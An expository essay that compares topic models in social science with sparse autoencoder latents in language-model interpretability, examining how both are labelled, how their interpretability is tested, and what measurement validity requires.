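# Interpretability and measurement validity: topic models in social science and sparse autoencoder latents

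## How topic models and sparse autoencoders work, and how their outputs get names

A topic model is a statistical model that sorts a large collection of texts by theme without being given a list of themes. It describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does something similar with a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model turns text into. It learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary. These entries are called latents.

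Social scientists use topic models to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as how much attention a senator pays to immigration. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use SAEs to find out what a language model represents (the properties that can be recovered from its activations) and what it uses to produce its output. Both groups depend on labels, which are the names researchers give topics and the short descriptions people or language models give latents. A topic or latent is interpretable if people find a consistent meaning in it. That meaning may still be wrong, and political scientists have worried about this since they took up topic models around 2010.

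### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, set it out as an imaginary recipe for producing a document:

1. Draw the document's topic shares, meaning the proportion of the document that belongs to each topic. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one.
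2. For each word position, pick one topic at random, with the topic shares as the odds.
3. Pick a word at random from that topic's word distribution.

Nobody thinks people write this way. Word order plays no part at all, and the researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance. What the recipe provides is a formula for how probable any word is in any document. Write θ(d,k) for the share of topic k in document d, and β(k,w) for the probability of word w in topic k. Then

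p(w in d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) × β(k,w)

Take an invented collection with a vocabulary of four words. Topic 1 gives "tax" a probability of 0.5, "budget" 0.4 and "school" 0.1. Topic 2 gives "school" 0.5, "teacher" 0.4 and "budget" 0.1. Three documents of 100 words each, with different topic shares, would on average have these word counts:

| Document | Share of topic 1 | Share of topic 2 | tax | budget | school | teacher |
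|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 | 37 | 14 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 16 | 42 | 32 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 20 |

The 37 for "budget" in document A, for instance, is 100 × (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Fitting the model means working backwards from the four columns of counts alone to find topic shares and word distributions that make those counts probable. An exact calculation is infeasible for real collections, so Blei and colleagues alternate between two approximate steps. They estimate each document's topic shares with the word distributions held fixed, then update the word distributions with those estimates held fixed, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

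More than one set of topics can fit the word counts well, even in the toy case. If topic 1 had the word proportions of document A and topic 2 had those of document B, the fit would be exactly as good, but document C would be 43 percent topic 1 instead of 50 percent. The result depends partly on the Dirichlet distribution in step 1, which can favour documents that concentrate on few topics. On real data, it also depends on where the search starts. The search can get stuck at a point where several topics are identical, so Blei and colleagues started each topic from five actual documents.

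Either way, the output topics are labeled only "topic 1" and "topic 2". Most people would call them something like public finance and education, but the calculation doesn't include those names.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of numbers h, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each number, or coordinate, corresponds roughly to one neuron. Studying the coordinates one at a time is mostly disappointing because single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for the coordinate most closely tied to apostrophes in a small open language model and found that it carried different information at different strengths of activation.

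A popular hypothesis about the cause is superposition. A list of 512 numbers allows only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model may need to represent far more properties than that. But if most properties are absent from most texts, each can have its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and they will seldom interfere. On this view, the natural unit of analysis is a direction that involves many neurons, and there should be more directions than neurons.

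An SAE is a way of searching for such directions. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an encoder f turns the activation h into a code z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

Here b is a constant offset, and D is the dictionary, with one column for each latent. The column gives the latent's direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is the latent's activation on this particular input. The code is usually much longer than h, but nearly all its entries should be zero. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues the encoder is a single layer: it multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and replaces any negative results with zero. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of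 activations, while the language model itself stays unchanged:

loss = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values in z, so it penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To illustrate the trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty, suppose h is (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, λ is 0.2, and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents, at 1.2 and 1.6, rebuild h perfectly with a penalty of 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56. The third latent alone, at 2, also rebuilds h perfectly, with a penalty of 0.40, so the loss is lower with one active latent than with two. Reducing that latent to 1.9 introduces an error of 0.01 but lowers the total loss to 0.39. This shrinkage is a known problem, and some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries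 instead.

Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of each direction. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the code, without making the code sparser.

LDA is fitted to make the observed word counts probable, and an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active latents. Neither objective includes a term for meaning. The two methods are so closely related that *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the SAE loss from a topic model. Researchers using either method hope that the parts of a compact description will match things people have words for, and quite often they do.

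### How both methods came to their present use

LDA came out of information retrieval. Blei and colleagues wanted short descriptions of documents that would help with tasks such as search and classification. In a footnote, they wrote that they used the word "topics" for the sake of intuition and made "no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables beyond their utility" in describing distributions over words.

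Political scientists have used topic models to measure what politicians pay attention to. Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010), in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, fitted one to more than 118,000 speeches, some 70 million words, given in the US Senate from 1997 to 2004. Paying people to read and sort that many speeches would have been very expensive. Grimmer (2010), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Topic Model for Political Texts*, used 24,236 press releases that senators' offices put out in 2007 to measure each senator's "expressed agenda", the attention the senator gives to each issue in public statements. His model therefore assigns a single topic to each press release and a mixture of topics to each senator, whereas LDA assigns a mixture to each document. By this measure, Daniel Akaka of Hawaii gave 36 percent of his press releases to veterans' affairs.

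That last sentence is about a politician's priorities, and the number it relies on is the size of a cluster that Grimmer named. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) point out in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* that LDA's designers did not intend it for this kind of measurement, and that the scholars who brought topic models into political science insisted on careful checking for that reason.

SAEs, too, are older than their current use. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, early ones worked on images, such as handwritten digits, and learned latents for features such as edges. They were first applied to language through word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained SAEs with 1,000 latents on embeddings from two standard systems, GloVe and word2vec, with 300 numbers per word. In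 the original GloVe embeddings, one of the coordinates on which "mathematics" scored highest had "intelligence", "government", "foreign" and "security" as its top words. After the SAE, one of the strongest latents for "mathematics" had "mathematical", "equations", "theory" and "quantum".

To choose their SAE's settings, Subramanian and colleagues borrowed an automatic coherence score from topic modelling, which measures how well a topic's top words belong together. The most coherent settings reconstructed the embeddings poorly, and the resulting embeddings did worse in practical tasks. So they capped the reconstruction error and chose the most coherent setting within that limit. They evaluated the result with an intruder test, also from topic modelling, in which people try to spot the one word that doesn't belong. The latents were therefore readable partly because the researchers had selected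 for readability.

Researchers began training SAEs on language models in 2023. That September, Cunningham and colleagues trained them on small models of the Pythia family, and in October the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had similar aims. In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. By 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had 138 studies to survey.

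### Who writes the labels, and from what

Topics are usually named from a list of their top words. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and printed the top fifteen words of four of them, under the names "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The name "Education" fits most of its list, which begins with "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers", but it doesn't fit "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which appear further down. Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were Haitian leaders in the late 1980s. Someone who saw only the name wouldn't know that the topic included words about Haitian politics.

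Grimmer was more thorough. For each topic, he read ten press releases drawn at random from those the model assigned to it with high probability, then wrote a label. Separately, he computed the ten word stems that gave the most information about whether a press release belonged to the topic. For the topic he called "FEMA", after the federal disaster agency, the stems include "disast", "storm" and "flood", which would have been enough to label it. For another topic, the stems begin "000", "project", "500" and "univers". These are hard to interpret without reading the press releases, which announce sums of money for projects in the senator's home state.

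Researchers also use judgement before labelling, when they choose the number of topics. Grimmer tried models with 5 to 85 topics. Models with too few combined separate issues into one topic, while those with too many spread one issue over several. He chose 43 as a reasonable middle, and a second kind of model, which estimates the number itself, gave 40 to 45.

With a topic model, the researcher chooses the concept after seeing the output, which is unusual for a measurement. As Ying and colleagues describe it, the researcher first has to decide whether a topic is coherent, then label it with a concept, and only then can ask how well the topic measures that concept. Someone writing a questionnaire about tolerance, by contrast, starts with an idea of tolerance and looks for questions to match.

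Researchers label latents in much the same way. The common method is to collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and look for what they share, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes in its outline of SAEs. The other method is to change the latent's activation and observe how the model's output changes.

An SAE can easily have thousands of latents, too many for anyone to read ten passages for each, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023 for neurons. A language model reads samples of text on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what activates it. A language model then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other samples. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted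 and actual activations.

The paper gives results for the first five latents in one dictionary, listed in arbitrary order, with descriptions by GPT-4. One latent, described as representing "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the description was useless for prediction, though a reader couldn't tell that from its wording. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a description about words with the letter W scored 0.55. The highest score, 0.57, was for a latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, which don't seem to form a single idea.

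Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations came close to the average quality of those people wrote from similar data. But the models of the time had trouble with patterns that depend on the token before or after the current one. They were also given only the input text, not the latent's effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that this is one reason scores fell in later layers, where a latent's effect on the output may be the best clue to what it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label based only on selected activating examples weak evidence of what the latent responds to. They report on newer methods, some of which describe a latent by its contribution to the generated text, while others search for counterexamples and revise the description when they find one.

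## What it means for a topic or latent to be interpretable, and how this is tested

Researchers have several tests for whether a topic or latent is interpretable, and each uses a different definition of the word. In an intruder test, a judge looks for the one item that doesn't belong, so a topic or latent counts as interpretable if its real items visibly go together. In explanation scoring, a judge uses a written description to predict where a latent is active, so somebody must also be able to put the pattern into words. Automated coherence scoring uses no judge, and a topic scores well if its top words often appear near each other in a large body of text.

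### Intruder tests for topics

In the 2000s, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model fitted to part of a collection assigns to the words in the remaining documents. Papers also printed a few sample topics, which usually looked sensible, but nobody had measured how often topics made sense to people. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) measured this with two tasks.

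In the first, word intrusion, a judge sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so that judges can't identify it just by its rarity. Most people shown "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow" pick "apple". When the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", they have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right. The topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder.

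The second task, topic intrusion, tests the topic shares a model assigns to a document. The judge reads the document's title and first few sentences, and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, has a low share. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and a random guess is right one time in four. Each judge's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share to the share of the topic the judge picked, so a wrong answer scores lower when the picked topic has a larger share. If the intruder has a share of 0.01 and the judge picks a topic with a share of 0.30, the score is ln(0.01/0.30), or −3.4. A correct answer scores zero, the maximum.

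Chang and colleagues used 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. They removed proper nouns because judges in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. They fitted LDA and two related models to each collection, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. pLSI is an older model that makes no assumption about how topic shares are distributed, and the correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to occur together. Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, did each set of tasks.

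One of the topics that failed was an LDA topic with the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

Surprisingly, across all the models, those with higher held-out likelihood tended to score lower in word intrusion. CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six combinations of collection and number of topics. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave held-out words about 4 percent higher probability than LDA did, on average. Yet judges did worst with CTM's topics in both tasks.

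Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. Models with more topics have finer-grained topics, which may be less useful to people. Also, CTM's topics are correlated, so the intruder may have come from a topic closely related to the one being judged. That would have made the intruder harder to spot and made CTM's topics look slightly worse than they were. Either way, held-out likelihood was a poor guide to whether people would find meaning in a topic.

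### Coherence scores from word counts

Hiring judges for every new model is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The one that became standard is normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words A and B,

PMI = ln [P(A,B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

NPMI = PMI / (−ln P(A,B))

where P(A,B) is the probability that both words appear in the same stretch of text. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, A is in 100, B is in 50 and both are in 40. If the words had nothing to do with each other, about 5 documents would contain both. The actual number is eight times that, so PMI is ln 8 = 2.08. Dividing by −ln 0.04 = 3.22 gives an NPMI of 0.65. The scale runs from −1 for words that never appear together to 1 for words that never appear apart, with 0 for words that meet as often as chance would have it.

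A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words, so ten words give 45 pairs. The counts usually come from a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia, as *Lessons from the Bible on Modern Topics* (2018) describes. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that NPMI agreed with human judgements of coherence better than PMI did, according to *Modelling Grocery Retail Topic Distributions* (2020). After that, researchers usually cited a higher NPMI as evidence that a new topic model was better than the old ones.

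If A and B each appear in only 5 of the 1,000 documents, but always the same 5, their NPMI is 1, the highest possible. Pairs of rare technical terms can therefore score higher than pairs of everyday words that are clearly related but also appear separately.

NPMI also depends only on a topic's top words. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) includes a clustering method that put near-synonyms such as "river", "lake" and "creeks" in one topic. The method's topics had very high coherence but described the documents poorly.

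In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) surveyed forty papers that introduced neural topic models, a newer kind built from neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Of the papers that used an automated coherence score, only 28 percent explicitly stated which reference corpus they had used. Lau and colleagues had checked NPMI against human judges only for the older models.

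Hoyle and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They fitted LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each. For each model, they searched over many settings and kept the version with the highest NPMI. Crowdworkers did word intrusion and rated how related each topic's top ten words were on a scale from 1 to 3. At least fifteen people judged each topic in each task. By their calculation, the eight judges Chang and colleagues used were too few to detect differences between models reliably.

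D-VAE had clearly the best NPMI score, with LDA second. The human results were much closer, with D-VAE doing better in word intrusion and LDA in the ratings. Judges found between 70 and 80 percent of intruders, about the same as for LDA in 2009.

To estimate how often NPMI would wrongly favor one model over another, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treated them as the output of two models. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores did not differ meaningfully in 31 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the task and the texts. The best automated score they tried was still wrong about a fifth of the time.

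The table gives four of the *New York Times* topics on which NPMI and the judges disagreed most.

| Model | Some of the top words | NPMI | Mean rating (1 to 3) | Judges who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-VAE | inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| LDA | bedroom, bath, taxes, listed, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| D-VAE | medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
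| LDA | city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports that nearly always appear together but that few people know. Such topics were typical of D-VAE. Judges said they knew its words about 70 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the other two models. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially. Part of the disagreement came from the choice of judges, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

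The second topic comes from property listings. "Taxes" and "bedroom" look unrelated to someone who doesn't know that the newspaper prints such listings, and only 23 percent of judges found the intruder, not far above the 17 percent expected from guessing. But the topic is a good one for that newspaper. A low score can mean that the judges don't know the collection, and a researcher who discarded every topic that failed would lose some useful ones.

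*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) concludes that tests should start from what people use topics for, which is mostly analyzing what a collection contains. Ying and colleagues had already moved in this direction for political science by adding tasks on word sets and labels.

### Intruder tests for latents

Subramanian and colleagues tested latents with lists of single words, as in word intrusion. That works for word embeddings, but a latent in a language model may respond to a word only in certain contexts, or to several words in a row. Paulo and Belrose therefore used passages in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and use that understanding to tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if the person couldn't describe the meaning in a sentence.

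The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent and have the activating tokens highlighted. The fifth activates other latents but not this one, and has about the same number of randomly chosen tokens highlighted. A random guess identifies the fifth passage 20 percent of the time. Because many latents look clear at their strongest activations and muddled at weak ones, Paulo and Belrose ranked each latent's activations by strength and divided them into ten equal groups (deciles). All four activating passages in a trial come from the same decile.

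They tested this on 56 latents from four SAEs, trained on different layers of SmolLM2, a small open language model with 135 million parameters. Human judges found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent in the top deciles. About a third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, did the same task. People and the model mostly did well on the same latents, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.85, though people did somewhat better overall. This is reassuring, since a model that succeeded on latents where people failed might be relying on patterns that people can't see.

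The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know what latents tend to look like. Their scores agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 on 40 latents. The crowdworkers in the topic studies had no such experience, and the chance levels were different too, so comparing the 65 percent with the crowdworkers' 70 to 80 percent doesn't show that topics are clearer than latents.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent stood for a single idea that is either present or absent, strong and weak activations should look alike, and the judge should do no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. When four passages came from the top decile and one from the bottom, the judge, a language model called Llama 3.1 70B, picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. With four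 weak passages and one strong one, it was right only about 13 percent of the time. The 51 percent result is enough to rule out the present-or-absent account for most latents, so what people see in a latent's strongest examples may not hold for the rest.

### Scoring written explanations

Most evaluations of SAEs involve descriptions of the latents, because researchers need to know which descriptions to trust. The oldest method is simulation, which Cunningham and colleagues used. A language model predicts a latent's activations from its description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that a latent is inactive on almost all text, so predicting its activations is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is active at all. They proposed tests of this that take less compute.

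In detection, a language model uses the description to predict whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model classifies them as fitting the description or not. Suppose a latent is active on the word "return" only when the text is about taxes, but its description is just "the word 'return'". This description would score well in fuzzing, since "return" is marked in the real examples and other words are marked in most of the others. It would score less well in detection, where the model would wrongly predict that the latent is active in passages about returning library books. A vague description such as "texts about taxes" could score well in detection without identifying the right word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

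They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages that activated the latent. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The score depends on the quality of the description as well as on the latent. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were specific but missed many weaker activations, while those based on the full range were often too broad. A poor score may mean that the latent has no consistent meaning or that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose wanted a test without explanations partly to avoid this ambiguity. Their human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with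 detection scores, so a latent can do well on one test and only moderately on another.

Good descriptions can help people predict when a latent will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search system, five medical experts read descriptions of latents and judged whether each latent would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, the latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts would probably do worse with typical ones.

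High scores are harder to interpret when the way researchers build the test reveals the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The runs are on Neuronpedia, a public website about latents. Each real example was a window of 17 tokens, and in 91 percent of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. Chen tested the rule "say yes if the middle token is marked", which ignores the description. It scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and on inactive examples, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the description scored 0.838. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well.

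Chen did not show that the language models had used this shortcut, or that it changed which latents ranked highest. The descriptions do contain information. When passages were cut at random points, so that the middle token was no longer special, a commercial model called Jev achieved an average simulation correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. But a score of 0.84 means little without knowing how a rule that ignores the description would score on the same examples. Other researchers have found high scores for SAEs trained on language models with random weights.

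Reliability, the degree to which repeating the procedure gives the same result, is also a problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew a new random set of example passages, the share in the model Pythia-160M was about zero for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. When they reworded the description instead, it was 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, but only 0.24 for fuzzing.

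The average over many latents was fairly steady, so researchers may be able to use these scores to distinguish a very bad SAE from a decent one. But a researcher who picked the ten best latents by simulation or detection would have no good reason to expect the same ten from another draw. Many published comparisons between types of SAE rely on such scores, yet for simulation in Pythia, the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent of the variation in scores, and the draw for 59 percent.

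### What judges see when a topic or latent passes

Two people can both find a clear meaning in the same words but disagree about what it is. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to interpret topics from three collections: computational linguistics papers, posts about software design, and US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017. Each person saw five topics, each shown as a list of 25 words, and labeled each topic and explained how they chose the label. They also rated ten statements, including ones about whether the words had a connected meaning and whether others would read them the same way.

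One Senate topic began with "freedom", "religious", "american" and "history", and further down had "cuba", "liberty" and "war". One person started from the top two words, labelled it "Religious Freedom in American Government", and wasn't sure that "cuba" belonged. Another started from Cuba, war and freedom, labelled it "Spanish-American War", and was puzzled by the words about religion. Hingmire and colleagues explain this by anchoring and adjustment, which psychologists have described in other kinds of judgement. In their account, people settle on a few words that stand out to them, then fit the remaining words around those. Which words stand out depends on what a person knows and has recently heard about. Several people read the Senate topics in light of later news, although they knew when the senators spoke.

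Agreement between people's ratings was poor or moderate for 8 of the 15 topics, and worst for the one about freedom. Hingmire and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to rate how related the words were, and it gave the freedom topic the top rating. They conclude that no single score can capture the quality of a topic. They define coherence as how the words connect, whereas a topic is interpretable to someone who can think of a situation in which those words would occur together. With at most 14 people per topic, the study can't establish how common such disagreements are. Hingmire and colleagues also don't regard different labels as a fault in themselves, since a software developer and a manager may each have good reasons for their own reading. That view is reasonable if the aim is to explore a collection, but harder to accept if a researcher wants to report how much attention senators gave to religious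 freedom.

An intruder test would not show which label is right. Hingmire and colleagues give the example of two topics from a survey about immigration that have five words in common. The researchers who ran the survey labelled one as a short jail term followed by deportation, and the other as deportation without prison. A reader could spot a word like "guitar" in either list even if the two labels were swapped.

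The same can happen with latents. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) ran the intruder test on 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw stretches of protein with certain amino acids highlighted, along with notes on what nearby parts of the protein do. Seventeen latents passed, meaning Claude found the intruder at least half the time. Jedryszek and Crook then tried a simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted. Across 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3 percent of the time and Claude 34.3 percent. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule.

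Some of this was to be expected, because the instructions told Claude to start from the type of amino acid. Amino acid type is also a real pattern that a latent may well respond to. But the descriptions of these latents, which Claude had written in response to a separate request, often also mentioned a context, such as a place where the protein binds zinc. When Jedryszek and Crook checked these contexts against a protein database, they confirmed 11 of the 16 they could test. All the claims about amino acids held up. To test for context, they suggest using intruders that have the same amino acid highlighted as the real examples. Without this control, a pass shows only that the judge saw some pattern shared by the examples shown, which may not be the one in the label.

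## What measurement validity requires

A political scientist who wants to know how much attention a senator gives to reproductive rights can't observe that attention directly. It is a construct, a concept that researchers measure through things they can observe, such as speeches, votes and press releases. An indicator is a systematic rule for turning those observations into scores. Measurement validity is the degree to which the scores reflect the construct. A topic that is easy to interpret may still be a poor indicator, and social scientists had methods for checking this long before topic models existed.

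### From a concept to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels, from idea to number. The top level is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term. For "reproductive rights" that could include abortion, contraception, fertility treatment and protection from forced sterilization. "Attention" is vague too, since a senator might speak about a subject every week and never sponsor a bill on it.

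The systematized concept is the definition a particular researcher adopts. Suppose our researcher chooses the proportion of a senator's words on the Senate floor, over two years, that concern the law on abortion or contraception, whichever side the senator takes. Someone may object that this leaves out too much, but Adcock and Collier treat that as a dispute about concepts rather than measurement validity, because a measure can only be right or wrong relative to a definition. A two-word label leaves the definition open, so it's hard to say what would count as an error.

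To build the indicator, the researcher fits a topic model to the speeches, finds a topic with "abortion", "women" and "clinic" among its top words, and labels it "reproductive rights". The indicator is the topic's share of each senator's words. Suppose two senators each devote 8 percent of their words to the subject as defined. Senator A talks mostly about abortion clinics, and the model assigns 7 of those 8 percentage points to the reproductive rights topic. Senator B talks mostly about whether health insurance should pay for contraception, and the model assigns 6 of the 8 points to a topic about insurance. Senator A scores 0.07 and Senator B scores 0.02.

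An indicator can miss part of the concept it is meant to measure. It can also include too much, for example by picking up speeches about judges' nominations that share some words with speeches on the intended subject. These mistakes also occur outside topic models. Adcock and Collier describe Paxton's work on scholars who included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but used indicators that considered only whether men could vote.

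Scores are the numbers for particular cases, and they can be wrong even when the indicator is sound. A program that splits the Senate record into speeches may credit one to the wrong senator, or a senator may have spoken only three times, too few for a reliable score. *Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan 2026), a lecture for economists, distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a working definition captures the concept the researcher needs, from observational validity, which is whether a procedure applies that definition correctly. Researchers can test how well an automatic method follows a written rule by comparing its results with a sample of speeches that people coded by the same rule, but the rule itself may be the wrong one.

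### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They prefer to treat validity as a single concept, with several kinds of evidence for it.

Computer scientists adopted this vocabulary late. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, wrote that measurement modelling, which links constructs to data through explicit assumptions, was "largely missing" from computer science. They drew on political science, education and psychology, and took their short definitions of reliability ("can it be repeated?") and validity ("is it right?") from Quinn and colleagues' paper on Senate speeches.

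Their main concern was harm from systems that score people. Some American healthcare programs, for instance, use a model that predicts the cost of patients' care to choose who gets extra help, assuming that cost reflects need. But cost also reflects access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. Only 18 percent of the patients selected with one such model were Black.

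The table applies six of the kinds of evidence Jacobs and Wallach describe to the senators' topic shares.

| Kind of evidence | Question | A test for the topic shares |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | See whether senators known for campaigning on abortion rank near the top. |
| Content validity | Does the indicator cover the whole concept and nothing else? | List the subjects in the definition and check which topics the model assigns to speeches on each. |
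| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other, validated measures of the same construct? | Compare them with the proportion of words that trained readers assign to the subject. |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores follow a different construct more closely than they should? | Correlate them with attention to health insurance. A very high correlation would suggest that the topic measures health policy in general. |
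| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that played no part in the indicator? | See whether high-scoring senators sponsor more bills on abortion and contraception. |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | See whether attention rises after the Supreme Court rules on abortion, as one would expect if senators respond to events. |

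The line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry, and some researchers merge the two. Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using the scores, including effects on society, as a seventh aspect of validity.

Convergent evidence is only as good as the measure used for comparison. COMPAS, a program that estimates a US defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that count arrests, since they would all include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest. Dell and Rambachan also warn that AI models used for measurement can agree because similar designs and training data lead them to make the same mistakes.

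Research on language models has since adopted this vocabulary. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with construct validity in mind.

### Reliability and scale

Measurement error can be random or systematic. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. If h is a person's true height, then the nth measurement with a ruler is

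ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. The heights people give on dating websites are another matter. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles wouldn't remove the error, and anyone who used them to compare men with women would overestimate the difference.

A measure is reliable if it has little random error. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rates teachers by changes in their students' test results. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the model seems unreliable. A measure can be perfectly reliable and still wrong, like a false height on a dating profile, which is the same every time anyone looks.

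According to Adcock and Collier, some methodologists accept unreliable scores as valid if they are correct on average, while others consider reliability necessary for validity. The stricter view makes more sense for topic models, because a researcher usually publishes the scores from one fitted model rather than an average over several. Nobody disputes that reliability alone is insufficient. Even if the scores that van der Ben and colleagues examined had been stable across draws of passages, the descriptions of the latents could still have been wrong.

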